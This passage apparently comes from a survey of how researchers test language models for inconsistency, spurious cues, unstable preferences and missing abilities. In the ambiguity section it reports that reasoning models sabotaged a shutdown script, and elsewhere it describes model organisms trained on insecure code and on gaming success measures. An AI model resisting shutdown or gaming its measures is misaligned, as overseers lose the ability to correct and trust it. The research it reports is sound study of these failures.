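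Testers can also ask a model to judge an answer it produced earlier, ideally in a new conversation so that it doesn't see the answer as its own. A model that gives an answer and then rejects it is incoherent. If the model accepts the answer, that is weaker evidence of good judgement, because it may have solved the problem again and compared the results without examining the reasoning.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

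In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) designed a test on which this way of checking fails. They took mathematics problems with sound solutions, mostly from the benchmarks GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (harder ones), and damaged the reasoning while keeping the right final answer. In some cases they removed a necessary fact from the problem, shuffled the steps of the solution or deleted an essential step. In others, they had Gemini 3 Flash write a circular solution that asserts the answer in impressive language. The set contains 1,001 flawed solutions.

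Nine models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 means entirely correct. The models ranged from OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. The researchers counted any grade below 3 as correct for a flawed solution. The models also solved the original problems and graded two kinds of control solution. The researchers gave the same four tasks to 195 people in the United States.

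| Task | Accuracy of the nine models | Accuracy of people |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or higher | 80.8% |
| Grade sound reasoning with a right answer | 90.5% or higher | 83.1% |
| Grade flawed reasoning with a wrong answer | 97.4% or higher | 80.3% |
| Grade flawed reasoning with a right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

In the last row, o1 had the lowest score, GPT-5 scored 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest. People scored 6.3 points lower at grading these solutions than at solving problems, while GPT-5 scored more than 40 points lower. Sun and colleagues call this difference the production-evaluation gap. Most people would reasonably expect anyone who solves such problems almost perfectly to also be able to spot a broken solution to one.

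The gap between how well models solve problems and how well they grade solutions is better supported than the comparison with people, and doesn't depend on it. People graded 240 items based on grade-school problems, while the models' scores also cover harder problems, on which the models graded less accurately. The gap does depend on what counts as a flaw. When a step was missing, all the models graded badly, and people's accuracy was close to chance. The grading instructions mention "logical leaps", but none of their six examples gives a skipped step as the reason for a low grade. Some graders may have thought the missing step was too obvious to write down.

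The same doubt applies to one of the published examples. A student must find how many of Jeff's 60 toy vehicles are trucks if he has twice as many cars as trucks. The damaged solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that the answer is 20. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, and Sun and colleagues classify its explanation as a forced rationalization, partly because it credits the student with an equation the student never wrote. But the solution does mention that 20 and its double add up to 60. This checks the answer without deriving it, and a lenient human teacher might also have accepted it.

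Many models also struggled with shuffled steps. These failures are harder to excuse because the instructions include an example of a shuffled solution with a grade of 1.

Sun and colleagues argue that a correct final answer biases a model grading the solution. If so, the answer is a spurious cue, because correct answers usually accompany sound reasoning but don't make it sound. They took flawed solutions that four smaller open models had accepted, and added 1 to the final answer while leaving the reasoning alone. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model. The rates were similar (52.2% to 85.6%) when they left the text unchanged and overwrote the model's activations at the final answer with those from the altered version.

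The answer clearly affects the verdict, but the experiment doesn't fully show that a right answer keeps the grader from detecting the flaw. Adding 1 to the answer introduces a new error, so a grader that had missed the original flaw for some other reason could change its verdict because it detected the wrong answer. The researchers also chose only solutions that the model had already accepted, so some verdicts might have changed if the model had graded the same text again. Regrading the unaltered text would give the right baseline, and checking which error the grader named would help show whether it had detected the original flaw or only the new error.

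The models' written reasoning partly supports the explanation Sun and colleagues favour. Models often solved the problem themselves before looking at the student's steps, then overlooked the flaw or explained it away. However, an AI system classified this reasoning, and agreed with human labels only 74% of the time. The researchers suspect that the underlying cause is reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, but they did not vary the training.

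### The dispute over consistent preferences

Questions about values have no agreed right answer, so testers check whether a model's answers are consistent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) made the best-known case that language models have consistent preferences. The study asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a set of about 500 that included receiving money and saving lives. It then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that represents how strongly the model favours it.

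The fitting method, a Thurstonian model, allows for noisy choices. It treats each outcome's utility as a draw from a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. If the draws are independent, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((*μ*_A − *μ*_B) / √(*σ*_A² + *σ*_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When both standard deviations are 1, a difference of 1 between the means gives a 76% chance of choosing A, and a difference of 3 gives 98%. Larger models fitted this description better. They were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no set of fixed utilities can represent. According to Trhlik and colleagues, the pattern survived translation into seven languages and changes of phrasing, capitalisation and option labels.

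Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated this type of measurement with seven newer models, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the basic finding is solid. But those choices came from the same lists of outcomes and used the same form of question, so the test can't show whether the models relied on cues specific to those lists or that form.

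Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences stay consistent when the options change slightly. They turned each of 100 statements from *Utility Engineering* into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable, by varying one property. For instance, a statement about a generator could range from a poor generator to an excellent one. Models then chose between each version and 30 unrelated statements. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome, so it should choose each version at least as often as the less desirable ones below it.

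On average, only 59.5% of the curves passed this test, although models chose the better of two versions 97.3% of the time when they were shown both together. The models could evidently rank the two versions correctly, but they didn't apply that ranking reliably when they compared each version with something else.

| Model | Curves that never fall, without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
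|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

A single dip fails the whole curve in this test. If each of the six steps went in the right direction 92% of the time, independently of the others, only about 61% of curves would pass. A dip from 95% to 90% fails the curve even though the model prefers the ladder statement both times and its preferences contain no cycle. But a completely flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, also had notably flat curves, so its result may partly reflect indifference to the improvements.

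Religion and personal freedom had some of the lowest scores, so Ajayi and colleagues suggest that incoherence is worst on topics where the training text contains disagreement. But religion has only one ladder and personal freedom has three, which is too few to support the explanation. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the ladders could contain neighbouring versions that hardly differ. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and GPT-5.5 checked them, with some human review.

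**Changing the task.** Trhlik and colleagues kept the options fixed and changed the task the model was doing when it chose between them. It might be writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or have no task. The model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning in that context before choosing. For the country comparisons, five models' choices differed significantly between two contexts in 37% of cases. Llama-3.3-70B had the same rate, compared with 10% for paraphrases.

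The differences extended beyond subjective traits. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices about which country is more democratic showed statistically significant differences in eight of the ten pairs of contexts. But on democracy and life expectancy together, the gap in average rank between richer and poorer countries moved by only 0.4 places across contexts, compared with 1.9 places on the subjective traits.

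Trhlik and colleagues then had the same models choose between 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*. The models' overall ranking of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts (the average rank correlation was 0.96), but the exchange rates between outcomes, such as how much money is worth one life, were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in video scripts and for none in the other three contexts.

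Whether this counts as inconsistency depends on what a user expects. Someone writing a video script for another person may choose what suits the script without changing their own opinion. Trhlik and colleagues didn't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user wants. Either way, researchers can't assume that the values they measure without a task will hold in every other setting.

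**Changing what depends on the preference.** Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They asked for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told the model that a sponsor would fund an outcome if its entry won a competition. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. A panel of AI judges, who didn't see the promised outcome, picked the better text.

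The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The win rate was no better when the difference in utility was larger. Texts written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of their comparisons with texts from the ordinary prompt, so the models could do better work. They could also respond to the stated outcome, since texts written for a harmful cause won 40.5% of their comparisons with texts from a prompt that named no cause.

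Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences don't motivate models the way similar preferences might motivate an animal, and that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. The experiment supports the first claim for these writing tasks. The result is not in itself incoherent, since a person can prefer one charity to another and still write equally good appeals for both. The second claim is less clear, because preferences could matter more when a model has to recommend or choose something. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.

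### Why these results are compatible

The studies disagree mainly about how much a good fit proves, and less about the data. Suppose a model's utilities for four outcomes are 10, 2, 1 and −8 when it writes a news article, and 10, 1, 2 and −8 when it writes a school essay. The exchange rate between the two middle outcomes falls fourfold, from 2 to 0.5, even though five of the six pairwise preferences stay the same and the overall ranking looks stable. Most pairs in a broad list are far apart in value, like nuclear war and a small sum of money, and a model can order these reliably while its ranking of close alternatives changes with the context.

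Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to some of the ladder choices and used it to predict the rest. A version's place on its ladder helped to predict the held-out choices for about 95% of ladders, even though 40% of the detailed curves contained a dip. Here too, then, a preference can predict most choices but be too unstable for a tester to rely on when the choice is close.

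Models also express different preferences when asked in different ways. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether a model's numerical answers to several types of question could come from a single set of dollar values. In all six models they could not, and changing the type of question sometimes reversed which of two offers the model seemed to prefer. The test assumes that a model values money in a simple way, with no budget limits, so it rejects only one account of the model's preferences.

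Asking a model how it would behave doesn't get around the problem. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that the most capable models are better than smaller ones at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but no better at identifying their own tendencies. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites similar evidence that models stated almost identical values but often departed from them in their behaviour.

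The studies conflict on the effect of scale. *Utility Engineering* found that preferences became more consistent as models grew, whereas GPT-5.4 did worse on the ladders than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, with or without written reasoning. Three sizes of one product are weak evidence for a general claim, especially since developers often train small models on the output of large ones. Among the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama-3.1-8B the least. A more capable model may better notice what a context calls for, or it may answer more decisively, which makes any shift easier to detect. Larger models may therefore have more consistent preferences within one type of question and still vary more between settings.

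## Ruling out chance, ambiguity, indifference and missing ability

A model can contradict itself without any spurious cue. Some of its answers differ by chance. It may also interpret an ambiguous question in different ways, have to choose between two options when it has no preference, or guess when it lacks the ability to answer. A tester who finds an inconsistency should check for these causes before attributing it to a spurious cue.

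### Separating chance from consistent error

Suppose a tester asks a model the same multiple-choice question 30 times, and the right answer is A. If the model answers B every time, repeating the question won't help, because the error is consistent. If it answers A, B, C and D about equally often, most of its answers are still wrong, but it isn't favoring any one option. Statisticians call the consistent part of an error "bias" and the part that varies between attempts "variance".

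Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to study how language models fail. Their main measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that a sample gives to the right answer. Let *y* be a distribution with all its probability on the right answer and *f* the model's distribution in one sample. Let *f̄* be the geometric mean of *f* over all samples, rescaled to add up to 1, which represents the model's central answer. Then

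average error = *D*(*y* ‖ *f̄*) + average of *D*(*f̄* ‖ *f*)

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term is the bias (squared, by convention) and the second is the variance. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between samples rather than from a consistent wrong answer:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

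Both sums run over all questions in a test. A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means all of its error comes from variation.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) shows that when each sample is a single letter, you can approximate error-incoherence by counting answers. Suppose the 30 answers are 21 Bs, 6 As and 3 Cs, and A is right. The model was wrong 24 times and gave an answer other than its most common one 9 times, so error-incoherence is about 9/24, or 0.375.

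A model can make a consistent error because it always follows a misleading cue or because it has a mistaken belief, so low error-incoherence is not evidence of a cue. High error-incoherence does not rule out a cue either. A cue might raise the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 40%, and the model's answers would then vary even though the cue caused most of the errors.

To detect a partial effect like this, a tester has to compare rates over enough repeats. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer in 14 of 20 samples when a suspected cue is present and in 9 of 20 when it is absent. The difference is 25 percentage points, but its standard error is about 15 points, so chance could easily explain it. If the rates stay the same over 100 samples of each version, the standard error falls to about 7 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference, at least for that question.

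Combining many samples also removes chance errors. Hägele and colleagues sampled 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. A wrong answer that remains after averaging therefore needs an explanation other than chance. But a right answer after averaging doesn't rule out a cue, because a weak cue may change many individual answers without changing the most common one.

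### Whether more capable models vary more

*The Hot Mess of AI* grew out of a conjecture by one of its authors, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He supported it with a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by how well their behaviour fitted a single consistent set of goals. Entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence. The survey measured opinions, so it could motivate the conjecture but not test it.

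For the later study, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU, software repairs from SWE-bench (which scores code by running tests on it), and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they usually varied the worked examples in the prompt, taking three samples with each of ten sets. The variance on these two benchmarks is therefore not all chance, and would include any change in a model's answer caused by an irrelevant feature of the examples.

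Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or the number of actions it took, in every task and for every leading model the researchers tested. Questions that need long reasoning are also harder, so they compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at the median length and found that the longer half had higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a different explanation for this result. A short plausible argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one may support several. The extra variation would then come from the questions, not the models. The researchers also did not set the length of each attempt. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This was the closest they came to varying length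 experimentally, and it is evidence against longer reasoning increasing the variation. Long reasoning is a useful sign that a tester needs more repeats, but these results don't show that it causes the variation.

The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on question difficulty. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence was lower on the easiest questions and tended to be higher on the hardest, though the increase was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models showed no such increase.

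They also trained very small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. But these networks always chose the most probable token, so the variance came from their different starting points, not random sampling.

Graham and colleagues object that error-incoherence can rise just because a model becomes more accurate. Suppose two models are equally consistent, each giving its usual answer in 8 of 9 samples. If that answer is right, the bias term almost vanishes and the whole error counts as variance, so error-incoherence is 1. If that answer is wrong, error-incoherence is only 0.125.

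The same thing can happen when one model is compared with a larger one over a whole test. Suppose each model answers ten questions ten times. The smaller model always gives the same wrong answer to five questions and answers the other five correctly eight times in ten. The larger model always answers five correctly and answers the other five correctly nine times in ten.

| Model | Answers that miss the right one | Answers that differ from the model's usual one | Approximate error-incoherence |
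|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.17 |
| Larger | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 1.00 |

The larger model varies half as often, but its error-incoherence is six times as high.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data. They calculated how spread out a model's answers were, how often two samples disagreed, how often a sample differed from the most common answer, and how often a model failed a question it usually got right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of the three families. The researchers report the same result for GPQA.

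Hägele and colleagues obtained similar results when they measured error with the Brier score instead, which uses squared differences between probabilities, but the objection still applies. When each sample is a single letter, the Brier version gives 0.89 for the model that is right in 8 of 9 samples and 0.11 for the one that is wrong in 8 of 9.

The LessWrong writer RobertM had earlier raised a related objection in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, arguing that the paper and its publicity switched between the technical and ordinary meanings of "incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein replied that some of the accompanying blog post had been sloppy, and he revised it to make clear that the measure concerns only the share of error due to variance, not the overall error rate or the consistency of successful attempts. He maintained that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors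 more coherent, and that this matters for predicting how advanced systems will fail. He replied before Graham and colleagues made their more detailed objection.

Error-incoherence measures only whether a model's remaining errors tend to be consistent. The larger models in these families contradicted themselves less often on the same questions, so the results don't support the broader claim that more capable models behave less consistently. The measure also can't identify what causes the variation. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and call for different remedies.

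### Ambiguous questions

A model may give different answers because a question has two reasonable readings. If a user asks how many people live in New York, about 8 million is right for the city and about 20 million for the state. A model that alternates between these answers is not contradicting itself about either population.

Ambiguity can also affect more serious claims about models. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave reasoning models a series of problems and told them to allow a shutdown. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated in the prompt that complying with the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance largely disappeared, and they concluded that the original instructions had been ambiguous.

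However, their clarification also told the models which of two instructions to put first. A model with some tendency to avoid shutdown might still obey that explicit priority, so the result does not show that ambiguity was the only cause of the resistance. It does show that the models were not pursuing resistance as a goal regardless of instructions.

A more informative test uses a separate clarification for each reading. In the New York example, one version would add "the city" and the other "the state". If ambiguity explains the variation, the model should give a stable answer to each version, and the two answers should differ in the expected way. If its answers still vary when only one reading is possible, the variation needs another explanation. The clarifications should leave the rest of the question unchanged and avoid suggesting the answer.

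### Choices between options of equal value

Indifference is harder to spot, because a model that has to choose will name an option whether or not it has a preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) showed how much this can matter in *Randomness, Not Representation*, which re-examined a result from *Utility Engineering*. In that result, GPT-4o seemed, based on its fitted preferences, to value lives in some countries more than in others.

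Khan and colleagues used 11 of the same countries and had GPT-4o compare every pair in both orders. In one version, GPT-4o answered on a four-point scale with no midpoint, so it had to favour one country. In the other, it could also choose a fifth option, "no preference". They ran each comparison three times at a temperature of 1, as in the original study, and converted the average ratings to scores from 0 to 1.

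The four-point scale produced a clear ranking of countries. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose the neutral option in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent preferences depended heavily on how the original study asked for them. They averaged ratings instead of fitting exchange rates, so they reproduced the general finding of unequal values but not the original calculation.

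However, indifference doesn't fully explain the ranking. If GPT-4o had broken ties at random, every country would have scored about 0.50 on the four-point scale too, but something pushed its choices in a particular direction. Graham and colleagues suggest that when a model has no clear preference, weak cues, such as associations with the names of countries, might decide its choice. The ranking could then result from indifference and weak cues together.

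The neutral answers may also be a result of preference training, which could teach a model that the acceptable answer to a question about the worth of human lives is that all are equal. The model could then choose the neutral option when one is available but still favour some countries in decisions that don't mention equality.

A tester can check whether a model is really indifferent by adding a neutral answer and then slightly improving one of the options. Suppose the model gives the neutral answer when choosing between saving 10 people in one country and 10 in another. If it is indifferent to the country, it should choose to save 11 people over 10, whichever country has the 11. If it still favours one country when the other option would save more people, it has a preference that its neutral answer did not reflect.

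In a separate experiment, Khan and colleagues had five models assess cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. The ratings clustered around the neutral point when the models rated letters one at a time, but were generally more extreme when the models compared two letters directly. A comparison can therefore make a slight difference look like a strong preference, even when the scale has a midpoint.

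### Contradictions that are harder to excuse

Graham and colleagues tried to rule out ambiguity and indifference by using 175 short questions that a competent reader should understand in only one way and that have high stakes or clear-cut answers. Examples include whether it is fine to drive after four beers in two hours, and whether a person who finds a wallet may keep the cash and post the wallet back. Other questions concern AI safety, the model's tools and goals, and users with mistaken beliefs.

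The models could answer in their own words, so they could say that a question was unclear or that they had no preference. If a model gave one of these answers every time, the researchers counted it as a single consistent position.

They drew 20 answers to each question from every model. Claude Opus 4.8 then read all 20 together and sorted them into groups, so that answers in different groups expressed incompatible positions. The researchers measured the spread with Shannon entropy:

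*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. If 15 answers say that it is wrong to keep the cash and 5 say that it is fine, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The entropy is 0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386, or about 0.56 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). Raising *e* to this power gives about 1.75 effective positions. Twenty compatible answers give an entropy of 0 and one position, while an even split gives 0.69 nats and two positions.

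The 16 ordinary chat models averaged 0.06 nats, or 1.06 effective positions. A model would get about the same average if it gave one incompatible answer out of 20 on 30% of questions and none on the rest. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and ranged from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, so the low average doesn't depend only on the strongest ones.

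The results were different for models that had undergone narrow fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples from one domain. Researchers use such models as "model organisms", deliberately flawed systems for studying a problem that might arise elsewhere. All the model organisms in this study started from GPT-4.1. One was trained on insecure code, another on examples of gaming a stated measure of success, and two on economics answers with a political slant.

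Their average entropy was 0.10 to 0.85 nats higher than that of the ordinary models. The insecure-code model averaged 0.89 nats, or about 2.4 effective positions per question. When asked who it was, GPT-4.1 took the same position 20 times, whereas the insecure-code model gave five incompatible identities.

Earlier researchers had trained another model on harmless-looking facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model often identified itself as Hitler, which they interpreted as a persona. Graham and colleagues found that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?". The model seems to have learned to associate Hitler with many kinds of questions, rather than learning a stable identity.

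This matters because researchers usually assess model organisms by how often they give harmful answers. A model that gives harmful answers half the time might have a consistent goal that shows only in some situations, or it might switch between incompatible positions at random, and researchers can't tell which from the rate alone.

Missing ability may explain part of the incoherence. The two least coherent models, the insecure-code model and the one that had learned to game measures, solved only 78% and 74% of GSM8K problems, while GPT-4.1 solved 94%. But most of the other models were as accurate as GPT-4.1 and still contradicted themselves more often than it did, so a general loss of ability cannot be the whole explanation.

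Adding reasoning to the training examples reduced entropy by 0.16 to 0.33 nats in three models, but it remained well above that of the ordinary models. Mixing the economics examples with an equal number of harmless ones restored coherence. Graham and colleagues ran only a few trials of this kind and don't claim to know which part of the fine-tuning causes the contradictions.

The researchers decided which questions in the set were clear and important, and they had no independent test of those decisions. Developers also teach models to give many of the answers the researchers regarded as clear-cut. The set may therefore make ordinary chat models look more consistent than they would be on questions their training covered less directly.

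Twenty samples can also miss rare contradictions. If a model takes an incompatible position 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in 20 samples. Low entropy, like low error-incoherence, doesn't show whether a consistent answer depends on a cue.

The judge's sorting appears reliable. When the answers were reordered, the judge made the same decision in 92% of cases about whether they contained more than one position. A much smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, matched the judge's decisions equally often. The judge also sorted 87 artificial sets of answers correctly. Comparison with an automatic method that groups texts by similarity provides weaker evidence. That method split 95% of the sets that the judge had split, but it produced an average of 6.3 groups per set, compared with the judge's 1.5, so it would agree with most splits, right or wrong.

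**Separating random variation from the effect of a cue.** A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to testing for cues. Graham and colleagues asked 20 factual questions in three ways, one neutral and two with an irrelevant addition. For example, the user might hope that shaving makes hair grow back thicker, or hope that it doesn't. They collected 20 answers to each version, and the judge sorted all 60 without seeing which version they came from. The total entropy then splits into two parts:

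*H*(*G*) = *I*(*G*; *V*) + *H*(*G* | *V*)

*G* is the group an answer belongs to, and *V* is the version of the question. *H*(*G* | *V*) is the average spread within a version. *I*(*G*; *V*) is the extra spread from pooling the versions, so it reflects the effect of the irrelevant addition.

Suppose a model answers "no" all 20 times to each of two versions and "yes" all 20 times to the third. The total is 0.64 nats, all of it from the difference between versions. If the model instead answers "yes" a third of the time in every version, the overall mix of answers and the total are the same, but none of the total comes from the version. Only the first case shows that the addition matters. With 60 yes-or-no answers, random differences between the three versions would add about 0.02 nats to *I* on average, so values that small are weak evidence of an effect.

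Every ordinary chat model took a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions, and half of them did so on all 20. The insecure-code model and the one that had learned to game measures never did. Where answers varied noticeably, the spread within each version of a question was several times larger than the spread between versions. Most of the contradictions in these fine-tuned models therefore came from random variation, and the irrelevant additions explained little. Twenty questions are too few to generalise the result to other cues.

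### When the model lacks the ability

A gap in ability can look like inconsistency because people expect certain abilities to go together. Anyone who knows that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother should also know that Tom Cruise is her son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) showed that language models often fail to make this connection. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the child only 33% of the time.

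The celebrity results could reflect how often each name appears in the training text, so the researchers also fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. The models could complete a fact in the order they had learned it, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. They could reverse such a statement when it was in the prompt, so they had the necessary logic but couldn't retrieve a stored fact in the other direction.

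Those figures come from older models. A current system might recall both names in its written reasoning or look them up online, so a tester using the example today should ask both questions again with search switched off.

The reversal curse is not in itself evidence of shortcut learning. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but doesn't necessarily make A more probable after B. The name "Tom Cruise" determines who the mother is, so it is not a spurious cue. The model can also fail the reversed question, which asks who her son is, without being misled by anything in it. To show that a shortcut is the cause, a tester would have to find some other feature, such as how famous a name is, and show that changing it changes the answer when the model has the relevant fact.

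**Failures in visual tasks.** *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a benchmark designed to test whether models can keep returning to an image as they reason. It has 17 tasks with five images each. The tasks include counting the closed loops in a tangle of rope, following a line through several crossings, and finding differences between two panels. A single description in words would lose the detail these tasks require.

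Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per image. The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, got 10.6% right (9 of 85) and failed every item in 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. The comparison doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. Five images per task are too few to compare models precisely, but the gap between models and people is too large to be due to chance.

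Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the cost per item nearly a hundredfold, but accuracy rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%. Zhang and colleagues also ran a partial-input test, in which they withheld the part of the input needed to answer properly, here the image, to check whether answers still beat chance. Without the image, GPT-5.5 answered 2 of the 85 questions correctly, the same number as with the image at its lowest reasoning setting. The wording of the questions evidently reveals little about the answers, so a cue in the text can't explain much of the models' success.

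This test doesn't rule out misleading cues in the images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may guess where a line ends from where it starts, instead of following it. On the tasks that required an ordered list of points or regions, most attempts went wrong within the first two steps, and none was entirely correct. This could happen because the model guessed from the starting point, or because it couldn't see the line clearly enough to follow it. A minimal pair, in which the line starts at the same point but ends somewhere else, could help separate the two explanations. A model that relied only on the start would give the same answer to both images.

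Some wrong answers were very consistent. On two tasks that asked which panels differed, GPT-5.5 always answered that none did at its three highest reasoning settings. Because it gave this answer whether or not the panels differed, its errors don't point to any feature of the images, though a tester who saw only the wrong answers might suspect a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues interpret the answer as a safe default for a model that cannot make the comparison. The pattern resembles the general preference for "yes" in the grammar experiments.

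The researchers then allowed three AI agents to write and run their own image-processing code. Claude Fable 5's accuracy rose to 50.6%, GPT-5.5's to 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.8's to 24.7%. Code helped most when it could crop and measure shapes, but none of the agents solved any of the tangled-loop items. In one maze, Claude's code misclassified a shadowed hedge as a path, and the agent accepted the result. The models could plan solutions to many tasks but often couldn't extract the necessary details from the image or notice when their code had extracted the wrong ones. The failures without tools are therefore evidence of limited perception rather than a general inability to reason about the tasks.

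A shortcut during training could still have contributed to that limit. If most training questions about images need only a brief description of the scene, a model can answer them without learning to trace lines or compare fine details. This remains a hypothesis because Zhang and colleagues did not vary the training data. The benchmark shows only that an ability is missing or unreliable.

Testers can check for missing ability by asking for the skill on its own, or by supplying the fact or step that the model may lack. If the model succeeds with that help, it probably lacked what the tester supplied, though it may have had the knowledge and failed to apply it, as can happen in the question about walking to the car wash. If the model fails in every version of the prompt, with and without the suspected cue, there is little reason to blame that cue.

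These causes can also make a model more susceptible to cues. A model that can't solve a problem, or has no preference between two answers, may follow a cue it would otherwise ignore. Finding one of these causes therefore doesn't rule out reliance on cues, and the tester should repeat the comparison on questions where that cause is absent.

| Cause | Telltale pattern | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
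| Chance | Exact repeats vary as much as altered versions | Repeat both versions many times and compare the rates |
| Ambiguity | Each answer is right under a reasonable reading | Clarify each reading separately and check for stable answers |
| Indifference | Choices between near-equal options change with order or format | Add a neutral option, then slightly improve one of the others |
| Missing ability | Accuracy is low with and without the suspected cue | Test the skill on its own, or supply the missing fact or step |

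## Finding cues the model might be using

A tester who has checked for chance, ambiguity, indifference and missing ability still needs a particular cue to test. The easiest searches don't involve the model and need only a set of questions with their right answers. Others take more work and involve running the model on incomplete questions, studying its written reasoning, or using other models to propose cues and edit them out of examples. The main mistake is to assume that the model uses a cue because the cue predicts the right answers.

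### Predicting the label from half the input

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For example, "There are animals outdoors" follows from "Two dogs are running through a field". The answer should depend on both sentences, so a partial-input test hides the premise. If a classifier trained on hypotheses alone scores higher than it would by always giving the most common label, the hypotheses must contain clues to the label.

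Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran this test on two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, using a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67% of SNLI hypotheses correctly, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 54% and 52%, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label.

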